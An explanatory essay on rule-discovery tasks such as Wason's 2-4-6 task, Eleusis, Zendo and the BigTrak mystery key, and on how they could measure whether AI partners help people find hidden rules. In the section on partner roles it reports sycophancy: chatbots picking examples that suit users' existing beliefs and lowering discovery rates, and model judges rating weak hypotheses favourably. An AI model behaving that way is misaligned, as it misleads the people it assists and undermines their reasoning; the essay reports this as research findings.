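# Rule-discovery tasks as tests of whether AI partners help people make scientific discoveries

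## What a rule-discovery task is and why it might test an AI partner

A rule-discovery task is an experiment in which someone forms and tests hypotheses to find a hidden rule that the experimenter already knows. The best-known example is the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason described in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Psychologists have since used it and similar tasks to study scientific reasoning, because a session involves guesswork, experiment and inference but takes less than an hour.

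Researchers have also given such tasks to AI systems, sometimes to solve alone and sometimes to work on with a person. An AI system working with a person is an AI partner, which suggests hypotheses, tests, interpretations or objections. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) describes how scientists already use AI systems in much this way, to generate hypotheses and design experiments. It is hard to establish in a working laboratory whether this help leads to more discoveries, and rule-discovery tasks offer a more controlled setting. Their usefulness for this purpose depends on what they can measure about a partnership between a person and an AI system, and on whether the results would carry over to research.

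### One session of the 2-4-6 task

The experimenter told each of 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule about how three numbers relate to one another. The student then wrote down further sets of three, with a reason for each, and after every set the experimenter said whether it fit. Students were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. After a wrong announcement the session went on until the student found the rule, gave up or passed 45 minutes. Wason printed the record of one session with a first-year student aged 19, which went like this:

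| Sets she tested | Her reason | Answer | Rule she then announced | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12; 14 16 18; 20 22 24; 1 3 5 | Add two each time; even numbers in order | All fit | Start anywhere and add two each time | Wrong |
| 2 6 10; 1 50 99 | The middle number is the mean of the others | Both fit | The middle number is the mean | Wrong |
| 3 10 17; 0 3 6 | The same number added each time | Both fit | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount | Wrong |
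| 12 8 4 | The same number subtracted each time | Does not fit | Add a number, always the same one | Wrong |
| 1 4 9 | Any three numbers in order of size | Fits | Any three numbers in order of size | Right |

The hidden rule was only that the numbers increase, but she needed 17 minutes, ten tests and five announcements to find it. The first four sets she tried all got a yes because their numbers increased, so the answers gave her no reason to doubt "add two".

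A hypothesis is a candidate for the rule, such as "add two each time". A test is a case the investigator proposes in order to learn whether it fits the rule. The environment is the part of the task that answers each test truthfully according to the hidden rule. Wason's experimenter gave these answers, but in many later tasks a computer program does. In Wason's own comparison with science, writing down a set of numbers corresponds to running an experiment, the yes or no to its result, and a wrong announcement to a conclusion from uncontrolled data.

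The discovery rate is the share of participants or sessions that end with the correct rule, so it depends on when a session is counted as over. This student's first announcement was wrong, as it was for all but six of the 29 participants, but her last was correct. Being told whether each announcement was correct also gave her information that the environment alone would not have supplied, so the task is harder without that feedback.

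*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery* puts the same structure in general terms, for AI systems that run experiments.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses X for the set of possible tests, Y for the set of possible outcomes and H for the set of hypotheses, each a function h: X → Y that predicts the outcome of any test. Running a test x yields an outcome y, drawn from a probability distribution that depends on x and on the hidden mechanism f. The investigator can run up to B tests before choosing a final hypothesis, which should match f. In the 2-4-6 task, X contains every set of three numbers, Y contains only "fits" and "does not fit", and the answer does not depend on chance. Klahr, Zimmerman and Matlen, in *Improving Students' Scientific Thinking*, describe scientific discovery in general as a search through a hypothesis space and an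 experiment space, which correspond here to H and X.

Rule-discovery tasks fall into three families. In an induction game, such as the card game Eleusis or the building game Zendo, players infer a secret rule from cases marked as fitting it or not. The 2-4-6 task works the same way. In a task with an unfamiliar device, participants experiment to find out what an unexplained control does. Klahr's *Children, Adults, and Machines as Discovery Systems* (1994) summarises studies in which the control was a mystery key on a toy robot tank. A microworld is a small simulated system with its own laws. In one with an altered law of gravitation, for instance, the investigator sets the masses and distance of two bodies and reads off the force. According to Hugging Face's *Can LLMs play the game of science*, Robert Abbott designed Eleusis in the 1950s to simulate scientific discovery, with the secret rule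 as the law of nature and each card played as an experiment.

### Why a known answer matters

Wason observed that outside the psychology laboratory "there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences". Scientists can take a long time to settle whether a result is right, as happened with the A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making inorganic materials. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets. Other researchers then disputed what the products were and whether they were new. Zheng and colleagues recount that the developers later issued a correction, explaining that the compounds were new to the prediction platform and not necessarily to science. The developers' reanalysis confirmed 36 of the 40 syntheses that they had kept in the count.

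One can avoid the wait by asking judges to rate ideas on the spot, but then the result depends on the judge. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, collected 70 one-page research proposals from student teams, some working with AI and some without. Human reviewers put the AI-assisted proposals ahead by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. The language model GPT-4.1, rating the same proposals, put them ahead by 0.18. Nobody can yet say which is nearer the truth. (The two kinds of team also tackled the same research question in only one case out of 20, so even perfect judges could not have isolated the effect of the AI.)

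In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI hypotheses about puzzles from the scientists' own papers. The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. This may reflect sound judgement or attachment to their own ideas, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

Even with a reliable verdict on a discovery, we would still need to know what the same scientist would have found without help. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports, from an analysis of 41.3 million papers, that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who do not. But productive scientists may simply take up new tools sooner. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, avoided this problem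 by choosing about half of 31,020 preprints at random and sending their authors AI feedback. Those authors posted 12.55% more revisions in the following month than authors who received no feedback. This shows that random assignment is possible in real research, but the experiment did not measure truth, and a revised paper is not necessarily more correct.

In a rule-discovery task, the experimenter assigns people at random to work with or without the AI partner, then scores each final hypothesis against the rule. The comparison is between groups because someone who has already worked on a rule can't approach it fresh a second time. If 40 of 100 people find the rule alone and 55 of another 100 find it with the partner, the estimated benefit is 15 percentage points, subject to sampling error. The experimenter can also record every test and hypothesis, as Wason did, and look for the point at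 which a suggestion changed the course of the search.

Rule-discovery tasks are limited by their simplicity. The experimenter has to choose the rule to know the answer, and a rule that people can find in one sitting is seldom complicated. Klahr was already asking in 1994 whether findings from such simplified domains would scale up to domains that are more complex or involve more prior knowledge.

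### How an AI partner can enter the search

People work with AI in quite different ways, and their results differ accordingly. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who collaborated with an AI system gained 16 to 24 percentage points over working alone, even on problems the system could not solve by itself. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave one-way advice, people gained nothing on the problems it got wrong. The stage of the work also matters. *AI in Science*, an economic analysis, attributes strong returns to design aids such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and subtler returns to tools that generate questions. Six roles are worth distinguishing in a rule-discovery task: the partner can supply evidence, propose hypotheses, propose tests, interpret results, object, or solve the task outright.

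A partner that supplies evidence chooses which cases the person sees. This could help a great deal, as with the student, nine of whose ten sets had equal steps. One fitting set such as 3, 8, 40 would have shown her that the rule didn't require them. But a partner can also mislead with genuine cases if it picks ones that suit what the person already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) found discovery rates of 5.9% when an ordinary chatbot supplied the examples and 29.5% when the examples were random. The partner must therefore stay distinct from the environment, which chooses no cases and answers truthfully about whichever ones the person picks.

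Proposing hypotheses helps when the right idea has not occurred to the person, but it can also fix their attention on a wrong one. In some of the device studies, the experimenters opened with a suggestion that was always false. Klahr reports that 83% of Carnegie Mellon undergraduates still found the actual rule, against 33% of third-graders. Everyone received a false suggestion, so these figures do not show how much it reduced success. Some hypotheses may also never come up. Bao and colleagues looked for hypotheses predicting that an expected effect is absent. Human authors seldom proposed one, and all 26 language models did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors had proposed one, no model did. The parallel with number rules is loose, but the student's breakthrough similarly required her to accept that spacing made no difference.

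An AI partner can propose only tests and leave the hypotheses to the person. After the student tried 8, 10, 12, a partner might have suggested 1, 4, 9, which she didn't try until her tenth attempt. It might equally have suggested 14, 16, 18, which she tried next and learned almost nothing from. When the number of tests is limited, a poor suggestion uses up a test that could have taught the person more.

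An AI partner can make errors in working out what a hypothesis predicts, even though interpretation looks like the safest task to delegate because the answers are plain. He and Chen (2025) point out in *From Reasoning to Learning* that unreliable deduction at this step can hide real contradictions, so that a false hypothesis survives or a true one is thrown out. A good interpreter might also have noticed that the student's second, third and fourth rules were nearly the same rule in different words. Wason saw several students reword a rejected rule and take it for a new one.

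Wason noted that people can attack a rule without having a better one, by finding a case that breaks the rule but resembles earlier cases that fit. A partner that asked for such a case each time someone was about to announce a rule could prevent much misplaced confidence, though one that objected to everything would also talk people out of correct answers. At present, a partner is more likely to object too little. Bao and colleagues found that language models acting as judges placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, including weak ones that experts penalized heavily. That is close to sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or reinforce what its user already believes. Adding a critic also adds computation, which could itself account for any improvement, so Zheng and colleagues would compare a system that has a critic with one that lacks it but has the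 same model and a similar total computing budget.

Finally, the AI system may solve the task itself. A correct answer is the fastest help available, but the person may accept a wrong one and stop looking. Copying a correct answer also counts as a discovery. To distinguish copying from joint work using the discovery rate, the experimenter also needs to know how often the system succeeds alone, and that comparison means little unless the conditions match. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), for example, language models attempt the 2-4-6 task by alternating between tests and guesses for a fixed number of turns, whether or not a guess is correct, whereas Wason's students chose when to announce a guess and stopped once they were right.

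## How the choice of tests decides what can be learned

*Failing to Falsify* counts 21 of Wason's 29 students as having found the rule by the end of the session. Six were right at their first announcement, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried an average of 8.0 sets of numbers before their first announcement, compared with 3.68 for the 22. They had also tried a different kind of set.

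A positive test uses a case that should fit the rule if the current hypothesis is right, and a negative test uses one that should not. In *A Study of Collaborative Discovery Processes Using a Cognitive Simulator*, Miwa (2000) gives the example of someone who believes the rule is "three even numbers". For that person, 2, 8, 18 is a positive test and 1, 2, 3 is a negative one. The terms describe what the investigator expects, not the answer. Either kind of test can refute the hypothesis, a positive test if the answer is no and a negative test if the answer is yes.

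The incompatible-to-compatible ratio is the number of negative tests divided by the number of positive tests. Wason found a mean ratio of 1.79 among the six students whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 among the 22 whose first was wrong. Fifteen of those 22 ran no negative tests before announcing a rule. Among students who announced a second rule, the ratio was 0.50 for those who were right this time and 0.19 for those who were wrong, a difference just short of statistical significance.

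Wason calculated this ratio by comparing each set with every reason the student had given so far, not just the latest. In the session shown earlier, for example, the first four sets are all positive tests of "add two each time". But the fourth, 1, 3, 5, clashes with "even numbers in order", the reason the student had given for two earlier sets. If each pairing of a reason with a set is counted once, she has two clashes and eight agreements, a ratio of 0.25. Comparing each set only with her latest reason would give a ratio of zero.

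One of the six who succeeded, a third-year student aged 25, shows how a high ratio can arise. She tried 8, 10, 12 as even numbers rising in twos, 2, 6, 10 as even numbers rising in fours, and 6, 4, 2 as even numbers falling in twos, which got a no. Then she tried 8, 54, 98 as even numbers rising by any amount and 1, 17, 23 as numbers rising by any amount. She found the rule after nine minutes. Nearly every set was an example of the idea she wrote beside it, and the sets counted as incompatible because they broke ideas she had written down earlier. She was changing her mind quickly, which is not quite the same as trying to prove herself wrong. We also can't tell from Wason's figures whether varied tests led the six to the rule or whether they varied their tests because they already suspected a broad rule.

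### Five ways a hypothesis can relate to the rule

Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs, and psychologists came to call this tendency not to test them confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that this diagnosis confuses looking for cases that one expects not to fit a hypothesis with looking for the cases most likely to prove it wrong. These are the same cases in Wason's task, but not in general.

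Their argument compares H, the set of cases that fit the hypothesis, with R, the set of cases that fit the true rule. The hypothesis is correct only if H and R are identical. A positive test picked at random from H refutes the hypothesis with probability 1 − P(R|H), the share of H that lies outside R. A negative test picked at random from the cases outside H refutes it with probability P(R|not H), the share of those cases that fit the rule.

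Suppose that the possible tests are the 1,000 ordered triples of numbers from 1 to 10. Of these, 120 are increasing and six rise by 2 each time. Klayman and Ha distinguish five relations between H and R, and counting triples gives the chance of refutation in each:

| Relation | Hypothesis H | True rule R | Positive tests that refute H | Negative tests that refute H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H lies inside R | Rises by 2 each time | Increasing | 0 of 6 | 114 of 994 |
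| H surrounds R | Increasing | Rises by 2 each time | 114 of 120 | 0 of 880 |
| H and R overlap | Rises by 2 each time | Three even numbers | 3 of 6 | 122 of 994 |
| H and R have nothing in common | Rises by 2 each time | Decreasing | 6 of 6 | 120 of 994 |
| H and R are identical | Increasing | Increasing | 0 of 120 | 0 of 880 |

The top row is Wason's task, in which positive tests of "rises by 2" always get a yes. Only a negative test can refute the hypothesis, and a random one does so about 11% of the time, so ten in a row would all fail to refute it in roughly three cases out of ten. For example, the negative test 6, 4, 2 gets the expected no, whereas 1, 4, 9 would get a yes and refute the hypothesis.

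In the second row, the hypothesis and the rule are swapped, so 95% of positive tests now refute the hypothesis and negative tests never do. A person who followed Wason's lesson and tried only triples that were not increasing would be as badly stuck as his students were. Whether positive testing works therefore depends on how the hypothesis relates to the rule, so the habit is not in itself a bias.

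If all the rules in an experiment are broad, like Wason's, an AI partner that mechanically suggests cases outside the person's hypothesis will seem to give good advice. On narrow rules, the same partner would waste most of the person's tests. The incompatible-to-compatible ratio is a flawed score for the same reason, since a high ratio is good only when the hypothesis is too narrow. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) avoid this problem in *FALSIFYBENCH*, a set of rule-discovery games for language models, by classifying the relation between hypothesis and rule at every turn. They deliberately chose games whose opening examples suggest too narrow a hypothesis because, they argue, accepted theories have repeatedly turned out to be special cases of broader ones, as Newtonian mechanics did of relativity.

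An investigator can't consult the table, of course, because using it requires knowing R. Klayman and Ha show that one can still make a reasonable bet from the sizes of the two sets. Suppose that H is about as large as R, say 120 triples each, and that 60 of the triples in H do not fit the rule. Then 60 triples outside H must fit it. A positive test refutes the hypothesis in 60 of 120 cases, and a negative test in 60 of 880. The number of mismatches cancels out, so that for sets of equal size

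P(not R|H) / P(R|not H) = (1 − P(R)) / P(R).

Here the ratio is 880 to 120, so a positive test is about seven times as likely as a negative test to refute the hypothesis. The advantage holds whenever the rule covers less than half of all cases, and it grows as the rule covers fewer. Klayman and Ha think that real investigations mostly concern rare things. For example, fewer than one person in a hundred has schizophrenia, so someone with a theory of its causes will find mistakes in it much sooner by examining people who should have the condition according to the theory than by examining everyone else.

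"Increasing" is a fairly rare property too. It covers 12% of the triples from 1 to 10, and about a sixth of all triples when the numbers have no upper limit. The assumption about size is what fails in Wason's task. People build most of the conspicuous features of the example 2, 4, 6 into their hypothesis, which then covers only six of the triples from 1 to 10, while the rule covers 120.

Klayman and Ha add that the choice of test also depends on which errors matter more, since positive tests reveal false alarms and negative tests reveal misses. A personnel director who worries mainly about hiring incompetent people should check up on the people hired, while a doctor dealing with a serious infectious disease should retest those who tested negative. If the answers are sometimes wrong, no single result is conclusive, but much the same comparison holds. The investigator should prefer the kind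 of test whose chance of an unexpected result is furthest above the unavoidable error rate.

Wason's students couldn't use another kind of test, which starts from a case already known to fit the rule and checks whether the hypothesis covers it. In the example, a randomly chosen triple that fits the rule refutes "rises by 2" in 114 of 120 cases, compared with 114 of 994 for a random negative test. In an ordinary rule-discovery task, the investigator can't ask for a case known to fit the rule, so someone else, such as an AI partner, has to supply it.

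### Arguments that seeking confirmation is rational

Klayman and Ha considered an investigator with one hypothesis to check. Perfors and Navarro (2009), in *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse*, asked how someone should test when there are many possible rules and only a few have come to mind. If the investigator could list every possible rule, and all were equally likely, the best test would be one where the answer is yes under half of the remaining rules. Either answer would eliminate half of them, so seven such tests would pick out one rule from 128.

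Their argument depends on the rules the investigator hasn't thought of. Call a rule sparse if it fits only a small share of cases. If most rules are sparse, almost any case will violate most of the unconsidered ones. If the case also violates the investigator's own hypotheses, the answer is no under nearly every rule, so a no is very probable and will eliminate very little. Choosing a case that fits those hypotheses, a positive test, makes a yes more likely and brings the split between rules that fit the case and rules that don't closer to even. In a simulation with 128 random rules, each fitting about a fifth of the cases, and a learner who could consider seven rules at a time, positive tests eliminated rules faster than negative ones and stayed close to the best available strategy.

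To see whether people's hypotheses are sparse, Perfors and Navarro asked 16 participants to list rules that pick out numbers between 1 and 1,000. The participants produced 70 different rules. Of those that at least two people listed, 83% covered a fifth of the numbers or less. Exceptions included "even" and "odd". Every narrow rule has a broad opposite, so logically there are as many broad rules as narrow ones, but people rarely think of "not a prime number" as a rule. Navarro and Perfors (2011) later argued that the preference for narrow rules follows from the requirement that a good rule should group similar things together.

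The argument assumes that the rules are sparse, that people are not considering most of them, and that they are independent, so that learning about one does not help you learn about another. Perfors and Navarro regard Wason's task as the kind of case where positive testing is optimal. That is hard to accept for the rule he used. Once we know that 2, 4, 6 fits, the remaining rules include "rises by 2", "equal steps", "even numbers in order" and "increasing". The next triple that students typically try, such as 8, 10, 12, fits all four. It does eliminate some others, such as "the numbers add up to twelve", which one of Wason's students announced. But the hypotheses that mislead people are nested within one another, which the independence assumption excludes. The result may well hold on average across many unrelated rules but fail badly for Wason's rule.

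Austerweil and Griffiths reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses* (2011). They call a hypothesis deterministic if it makes a single prediction about the next event in a sequence. An example shows the part of their result that concerns falsification. Suppose your hypothesis predicts that the next number is 8, and you give 8 a probability p and 10 a probability q. Asking about 8 refutes your hypothesis if the answer is no, which has probability 1 − p. Asking about 10 refutes it if the answer is yes, which has probability q. Only one number can come next, so p and q add up to at most 1, and 1 − p can't be smaller than q. Asking about the number you predict is therefore always at least as likely to refute your hypothesis as asking about another number.

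They prove the same for the expected gain in information. The proof assumes that people predict the next event in a way consistent with Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, and that they test whichever hypothesis they currently find most probable. Four experiments supported these assumptions. However, the proof does not cover "increasing", the rule that made the bias famous, because that rule isn't deterministic: after 2 and 4 it allows every number above 4. The proof would apply to a scientist whose rival theories each predict one definite value for the next measurement.

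### Looking for two rules, or for opposites

Telling people to run more negative tests has had mixed results, though it should help if they fail because they run too few. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) recounts how Michael Gorman and colleagues told participants in a card game to test their guesses "by deliberately playing cards that you think will be wrong". This helped in the card game, but telling people to disconfirm their guesses did not help in the original 2-4-6 task.

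A change to the task that doesn't mention refutation works better. In 1980 Ryan Tweney and colleagues told participants that there were two rules to find, called DAX and MED. DAX covered increasing triples and MED covered all others, and the experimenter answered each triple with "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. Skelton and Tweney (2003), in *Multiple Goal Facilitation in a Rule Discovery Task*, report that the share of participants whose first announced rule was correct rose from about 20% to 60%, even though participants had more work to do. According to Klayman and Ha, participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as separate hypotheses and ran positive tests of each. A positive test of an idea about MED is a negative test of the matching idea about DAX, so people tested outside their first hypothesis without setting out to refute it.

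The names may have helped, since "MED" sounds like something worth understanding and "does not fit" sounds like a failure. Ball and Gale (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task*, compared the two sets of labels and found that looking for two rules helped with either set. Skelton and Tweney dropped the names and asked 30 people for one rule or for two. The success rate was 33% with one rule and 80% with two.

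But the second goal may not be the whole explanation either. Skelton and Tweney added a third category, ZIF, and asked some participants to find only the DAX rule and others to find all three. In each condition, between 71% and 88% of participants succeeded, even when they had only one rule to find. With 65 participants across four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, merely hearing of several kinds of triple seems to have been enough to make people test more varied ones.

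The examples people see also affect whether they find the rule. Branchini and colleagues describe experiments by Maggie Gale and Linden Ball in which participants began with 2, 4, 6 as an example of DAX and one example of MED. When the MED example was 6, 4, 2, about 75% found the rule. About 34% found it with 9, 8, 1, and about 20% with 4, 4, 4, which is no better than on the ordinary task. The triple 6, 4, 2 differs from 2, 4, 6 only in order, which makes the relevant feature easy to identify. The triple 9, 8, 1 also differs in spacing and contains odd numbers.

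Sandrine Rossi and colleagues ran an experiment, which Branchini and colleagues also recount, in which positive tests could fail. The rule was "decreasing", and participants learned that 2, 4, 6 did not fit it. Many guessed something like "ascending odd numbers" and tried 3, 5, 7. This is the fourth row of the table, where the hypothesis and the rule have nothing in common, so every positive test gets a negative answer. The participants received more than four times as many negative answers as a comparison group, and over half of them found the rule at their first attempt. They succeeded because the same habit of positive testing now gave them useful information, not because they had become better reasoners.

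Branchini and colleagues tried to produce the contrast by instruction alone. In one condition, participants listed the properties of 2, 4, 6, wrote down the opposite of each property, and used the opposites to make new triples. For "even" that might give 1, 3, 5, and for "increasing" it gives something like 6, 4, 2. Another group only listed the properties, in case careful attention to the example was doing the work, and a third group had no prompt. Thinking in opposites nearly doubled the success rate, and people more often found the rule at their first attempt. They did not test more triples than the others. They repeated the same hypothesis less and were more aware that direction might matter. (*Failing to Falsify* has since tried both this instruction and the two-rule version on language models.)

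The instruction is more helpful than "try to prove yourself wrong" because it tells people what to change, but it works only if they list the right property. Reversing evenness and spacing would lead someone away from "add two each time", but if they never noted that the numbers increase, the instruction wouldn't lead them to try decreasing numbers. An AI partner could supply the missing property, and an experimenter would then want to know whether the property or the suggested test helped.

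### What Eleusis and Zendo add

Number triples are convenient because every test requires the same resources and is independent of the others. Much of the difficulty of choosing tests in science arises because tests differ in the resources they require and depend on one another. The induction games include some of these conditions.

In Eleusis, one player is the dealer and writes down a secret rule about which card may follow which, such as "after a red card play an even one, after a black card an odd one". The other players try to get rid of their cards by taking turns to play them, and the dealer calls each card right or wrong. A right card extends a line across the table. A wrong card goes below the last card in the line, and the player who tried it draws penalty cards. In New Eleusis, a revised version from the 1970s, a player who thinks that no card in their hand would be right can say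 so and show the hand. A player who thinks they know the rule can declare themselves the prophet and take over from the dealer in calling cards right or wrong. A prophet who makes a mistake loses the role and takes a penalty.

In Eleusis, the same card can be right at one moment and wrong at the next, so players have to treat the history of the game as part of each test. They can also run only the tests that their cards allow, so an experimenter can see how people plan when the test they want is unavailable, which never happens with number triples. The rule in the example also accepts about half the pack at any moment. By Klayman and Ha's formula, positive and negative tests are then about equally likely to refute a hypothesis that covers as many cards as the rule does, so a preference for positive tests has no special advantage.

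In Eleusis, a player who plays a card expecting it to be wrong, and is correct, learns a little but picks up a penalty. Klayman and Ha describe the same conflict in a university admissions panel, which could test its criteria by admitting some students it expects to fail, but understandably doesn't. Payoffs also affect how people search in the 2-4-6 task. *Utilities in the 2-4-6 task* found that people whose practical goal made fitting sequences more valuable tested fewer and less useful triples and did poorly at guessing the rule. The ratio of negative to positive tests should therefore differ between Eleusis and the 2-4-6 task for reasons unrelated to the players' reasoning.

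Wason had to judge whether a student's wording matched the rule, and he noted from earlier research that people can use a concept accurately before they can put it into words. A prophet in Eleusis shows that they know the rule by calling other people's cards correctly, without having to state it. The penalty discourages players from claiming the role too early. An experimenter can therefore measure when someone became confident and whether the confidence was justified. Luck in the deal is a problem, though a computer version could give every participant the same cards. Players can also use each other's cards as evidence, which is why Eleusis has appealed to psychologists who study groups.

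Zendo, designed by Kory Heath, is closer to free experiment. One player, the master, thinks of a rule about small structures built from coloured plastic pieces, such as "contains at least one red piece" or "no two pieces touch". The master begins by showing one structure that fits the rule and one that doesn't. On each turn, a player builds any structure, then either has the master mark whether it fits the rule or calls for a quiz, in which all the players secretly predict the mark before the master gives it. A correct prediction earns a token, and a player needs a token to guess the rule. If the guess is wrong, the master must give a counterexample, a structure that fits the rule but not the guess, or fits the guess but not the rule.

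The material makes it easy to vary how broad a rule is. If a structure has three pieces, each in one of four colours, then one of the 64 possible colourings is all red and 37 contain at least one red piece. "All red" and "at least one red" are about equally easy to say and understand, but someone who believes the rule is "all red" when it is "at least one red" is in the position of Wason's students, and someone with the reverse belief is in the situation shown in the second row of the table. An experimenter could use such pairs to find out whether people, or people with an AI partner, adapt their tests to the situation or follow one habit throughout. Unlike three numbers, a structure also has no fixed list of features, so players have to work out whether colour, size, angle or contact is worth varying.

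The quizzes record how well each player can predict new cases during the search, long before anyone guesses the rule. A number task could include quizzes too, but in Zendo they are part of play. The counterexamples are more distinctive. Wason's students learned only that the rule they had announced was wrong, and in more than half the cases the next set of numbers they tried still fit that rule. A Zendo player receives a specific structure that the guess gets wrong, so the experimenter can see whether the player responds by widening the rule, narrowing it, adding an exception or starting again.

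So the master chooses some of the evidence as well as acting as the environment. A master can pick a counterexample that gives the rule away, or an unhelpful one that differs from the guess in six ways at once. The choice of opening pair matters too, given how much depended on whether people saw 6, 4, 2 or 4, 4, 4. To test an AI partner with Zendo, an experimenter would need a program that draws the opening structures and the counterexamples by the same fixed procedure for people with and without the partner.

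## Searching for hypotheses and for experiments

Choosing good tests doesn't help if the investigator never thinks of the right hypothesis. The rule in Wason's task, that the numbers increase, is at least a familiar idea. In other tasks hardly anyone thinks of the right kind of rule at the start, so we also need an account of where hypotheses come from. The psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar proposed an influential one, which describes discovery as a search through two linked spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments.

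### From one space to two

Burns and Vollmeyer (2000), in *Problem Solving*, trace the idea to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who described problem solving as searching a problem space. The space has a starting state, operators that turn one state into another, and a test for whether a state is a solution. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the states are arrangements of disks on three pegs and the operators are the legal moves. The solver looks for a series of moves that gets all the disks to the goal peg.

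Simon and Lea pointed out in 1974 that someone could instead look for a general rule for moving the disks, such as one in which the first move depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. That person searches a space of possible rules (the rule space) as well as a space of disk arrangements (the instance space). The two searches depend on each other, because the solver has to move disks to check a rule, and the result may suggest a better rule.

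The goal people have in mind affects which space they search. Burns and Vollmeyer describe an experiment in which people learned to control a simulated biology laboratory by changing its inputs and watching its outputs. Some knew from the start which output values they had to reach, and others learned this only after exploring. Those who knew the target from the start looked for a way to reach it, learned less about how the system worked, and did worse when later given a different target.

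Klahr and Dunbar applied the two spaces to science, with hypotheses as the rules and experiments as the instances. Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, divide discovery into three processes:

- **Searching for a hypothesis.** The investigator needs a frame, which is an outline of an explanation with slots still to fill, and then a value for each slot. Both can come from memory or from the results of experiments.
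- **Testing it.** The investigator designs an experiment, predicts the result, runs the experiment and compares the result with the prediction.
- **Evaluating the evidence.** The investigator decides whether the results so far justify accepting the hypothesis, rejecting it or testing it further.

Evaluation includes noticing when a result fits more than one hypothesis, which can be difficult. Fay, Klahr and Dunbar (1990), in *Are There Developmental Milestones in Scientific Reasoning*, describe a study in which kindergarten children saw two boxes of building pieces, such as one with sticks and curves and one with sticks and squares, and had to say which box an object came from. All of them answered correctly when the object contained a curve. When it was made only of sticks, it could have come from either box, and only 53% of the children consistently recognised that they couldn't tell.

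In the model, people can also run experiments for different purposes: to test a hypothesis, to fill one open slot in a frame, or to produce results that might suggest a new frame. An experiment of the last kind is neither a positive nor a negative test, because there is no hypothesis to compare it with. The incompatible-to-compatible ratio therefore leaves out these experiments.

### The mystery key on BigTrak

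BigTrak was a six-wheeled toy tank, about 30 centimetres long, with a keypad on top. A program for it contained up to 16 instructions, each with a command and a number. "Forward 5" moved the tank about five feet, "left 15" turned it through 90 degrees, and "fire 2" fired its cannon twice, with light and sound. In Dunbar and Klahr's first study, 20 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates with programming experience learned these commands in about 20 minutes.

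The experimenter then pointed to a key marked RPT and asked each student to find out how it worked. Students knew only that it was a repeat key, that it took a number, N, and that a program could contain it no more than once. They had to state a hypothesis before using the key, and they thought aloud throughout. A session ended when the student was certain of the answer or after 45 minutes. Unlike Wason, the experimenter never told them whether they were right.

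RPT N repeats the last N instructions once. If a program is forward 2, left 15 and fire 3, adding RPT 2 makes the tank repeat left 15 and fire 3.

Dunbar and Klahr describe a hypothesis about the key by four attributes: the role of N, the type of unit the key repeats (one instruction or a longer segment), the boundaries of that unit, and the number of repetitions. Eight complete hypotheses occurred to at least two students each. They make different predictions for a program of four different instructions, A, B, C and D, followed by RPT 2:

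| Hypothesis about RPT N | Role of N | What should run after A B C D |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last N instructions once (correct) | Selects what to repeat | C D |
| Repeats the first N instructions once | Selects what to repeat | A B |
| Repeats the Nth instruction once | Selects what to repeat | B |
| Repeats the whole program once | None | A B C D |
| Repeats the last instruction once | None | D |
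| Repeats the whole program N times | Counts repetitions | A B C D A B C D |
| Repeats the last instruction N times | Counts repetitions | D D |
| Repeats whatever comes after it N times | Counts repetitions | Nothing |

Seventeen of the 20 students began with the idea that N counts repetitions, and none began with the idea that it selects what to repeat. This is understandable, because the number sets how much of something to do on the keys they had just learned. Two counting hypotheses may differ in only one attribute, such as whether the last instruction or the whole program is repeated. But to reach the correct rule, students had to give N a different role, and once they did, they found the answer quickly.

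One of the shortest sessions shows how this can happen. The student began with the hypothesis that RPT N repeats the whole program N times. He entered forward 2, RPT 2, expecting the tank to move 6 units, but it moved 4. He then ran a program of four instructions with RPT 1, and only the last instruction was repeated. He decided that the key repeats the last step and tested this with forward 2, left 30, RPT 1, which gave the result he expected. To check that the number counted repetitions, he ran the same two instructions with RPT 4. The tank carried out the whole program twice instead of making extra left turns. He called this strange and ran it again. Then he suggested that RPT 2 would repeat the last two steps and RPT 5 the last five, or the whole program if it was shorter than that. He reached this idea in less than six minutes, after four different experiments. He spent about five more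 minutes checking it, mostly by changing N while keeping the rest of the program the same.

### Six regions of the experiment space

There are a great many possible BigTrak programs, but most of their details don't matter for finding out what RPT does. Dunbar and Klahr classify experiments by just two numbers, N and the length of the program before RPT, and divide the space of experiments into six regions. The last two columns of the table show what share of their experiments the adults and, in a later study, children ran in each region.

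| Region | Program | What the tank repeats | What follows | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One instruction, N is 1 or 2 | That instruction | Seven of the eight hypotheses survive | 15% | 30% |
| II | Several instructions, N is 1 | The last instruction | The key may simply repeat the last instruction | 25% | 21% |
| III | At least three instructions, N more than 1 but less than the length | The last N instructions | Only the correct rule survives | 17% | 17% |
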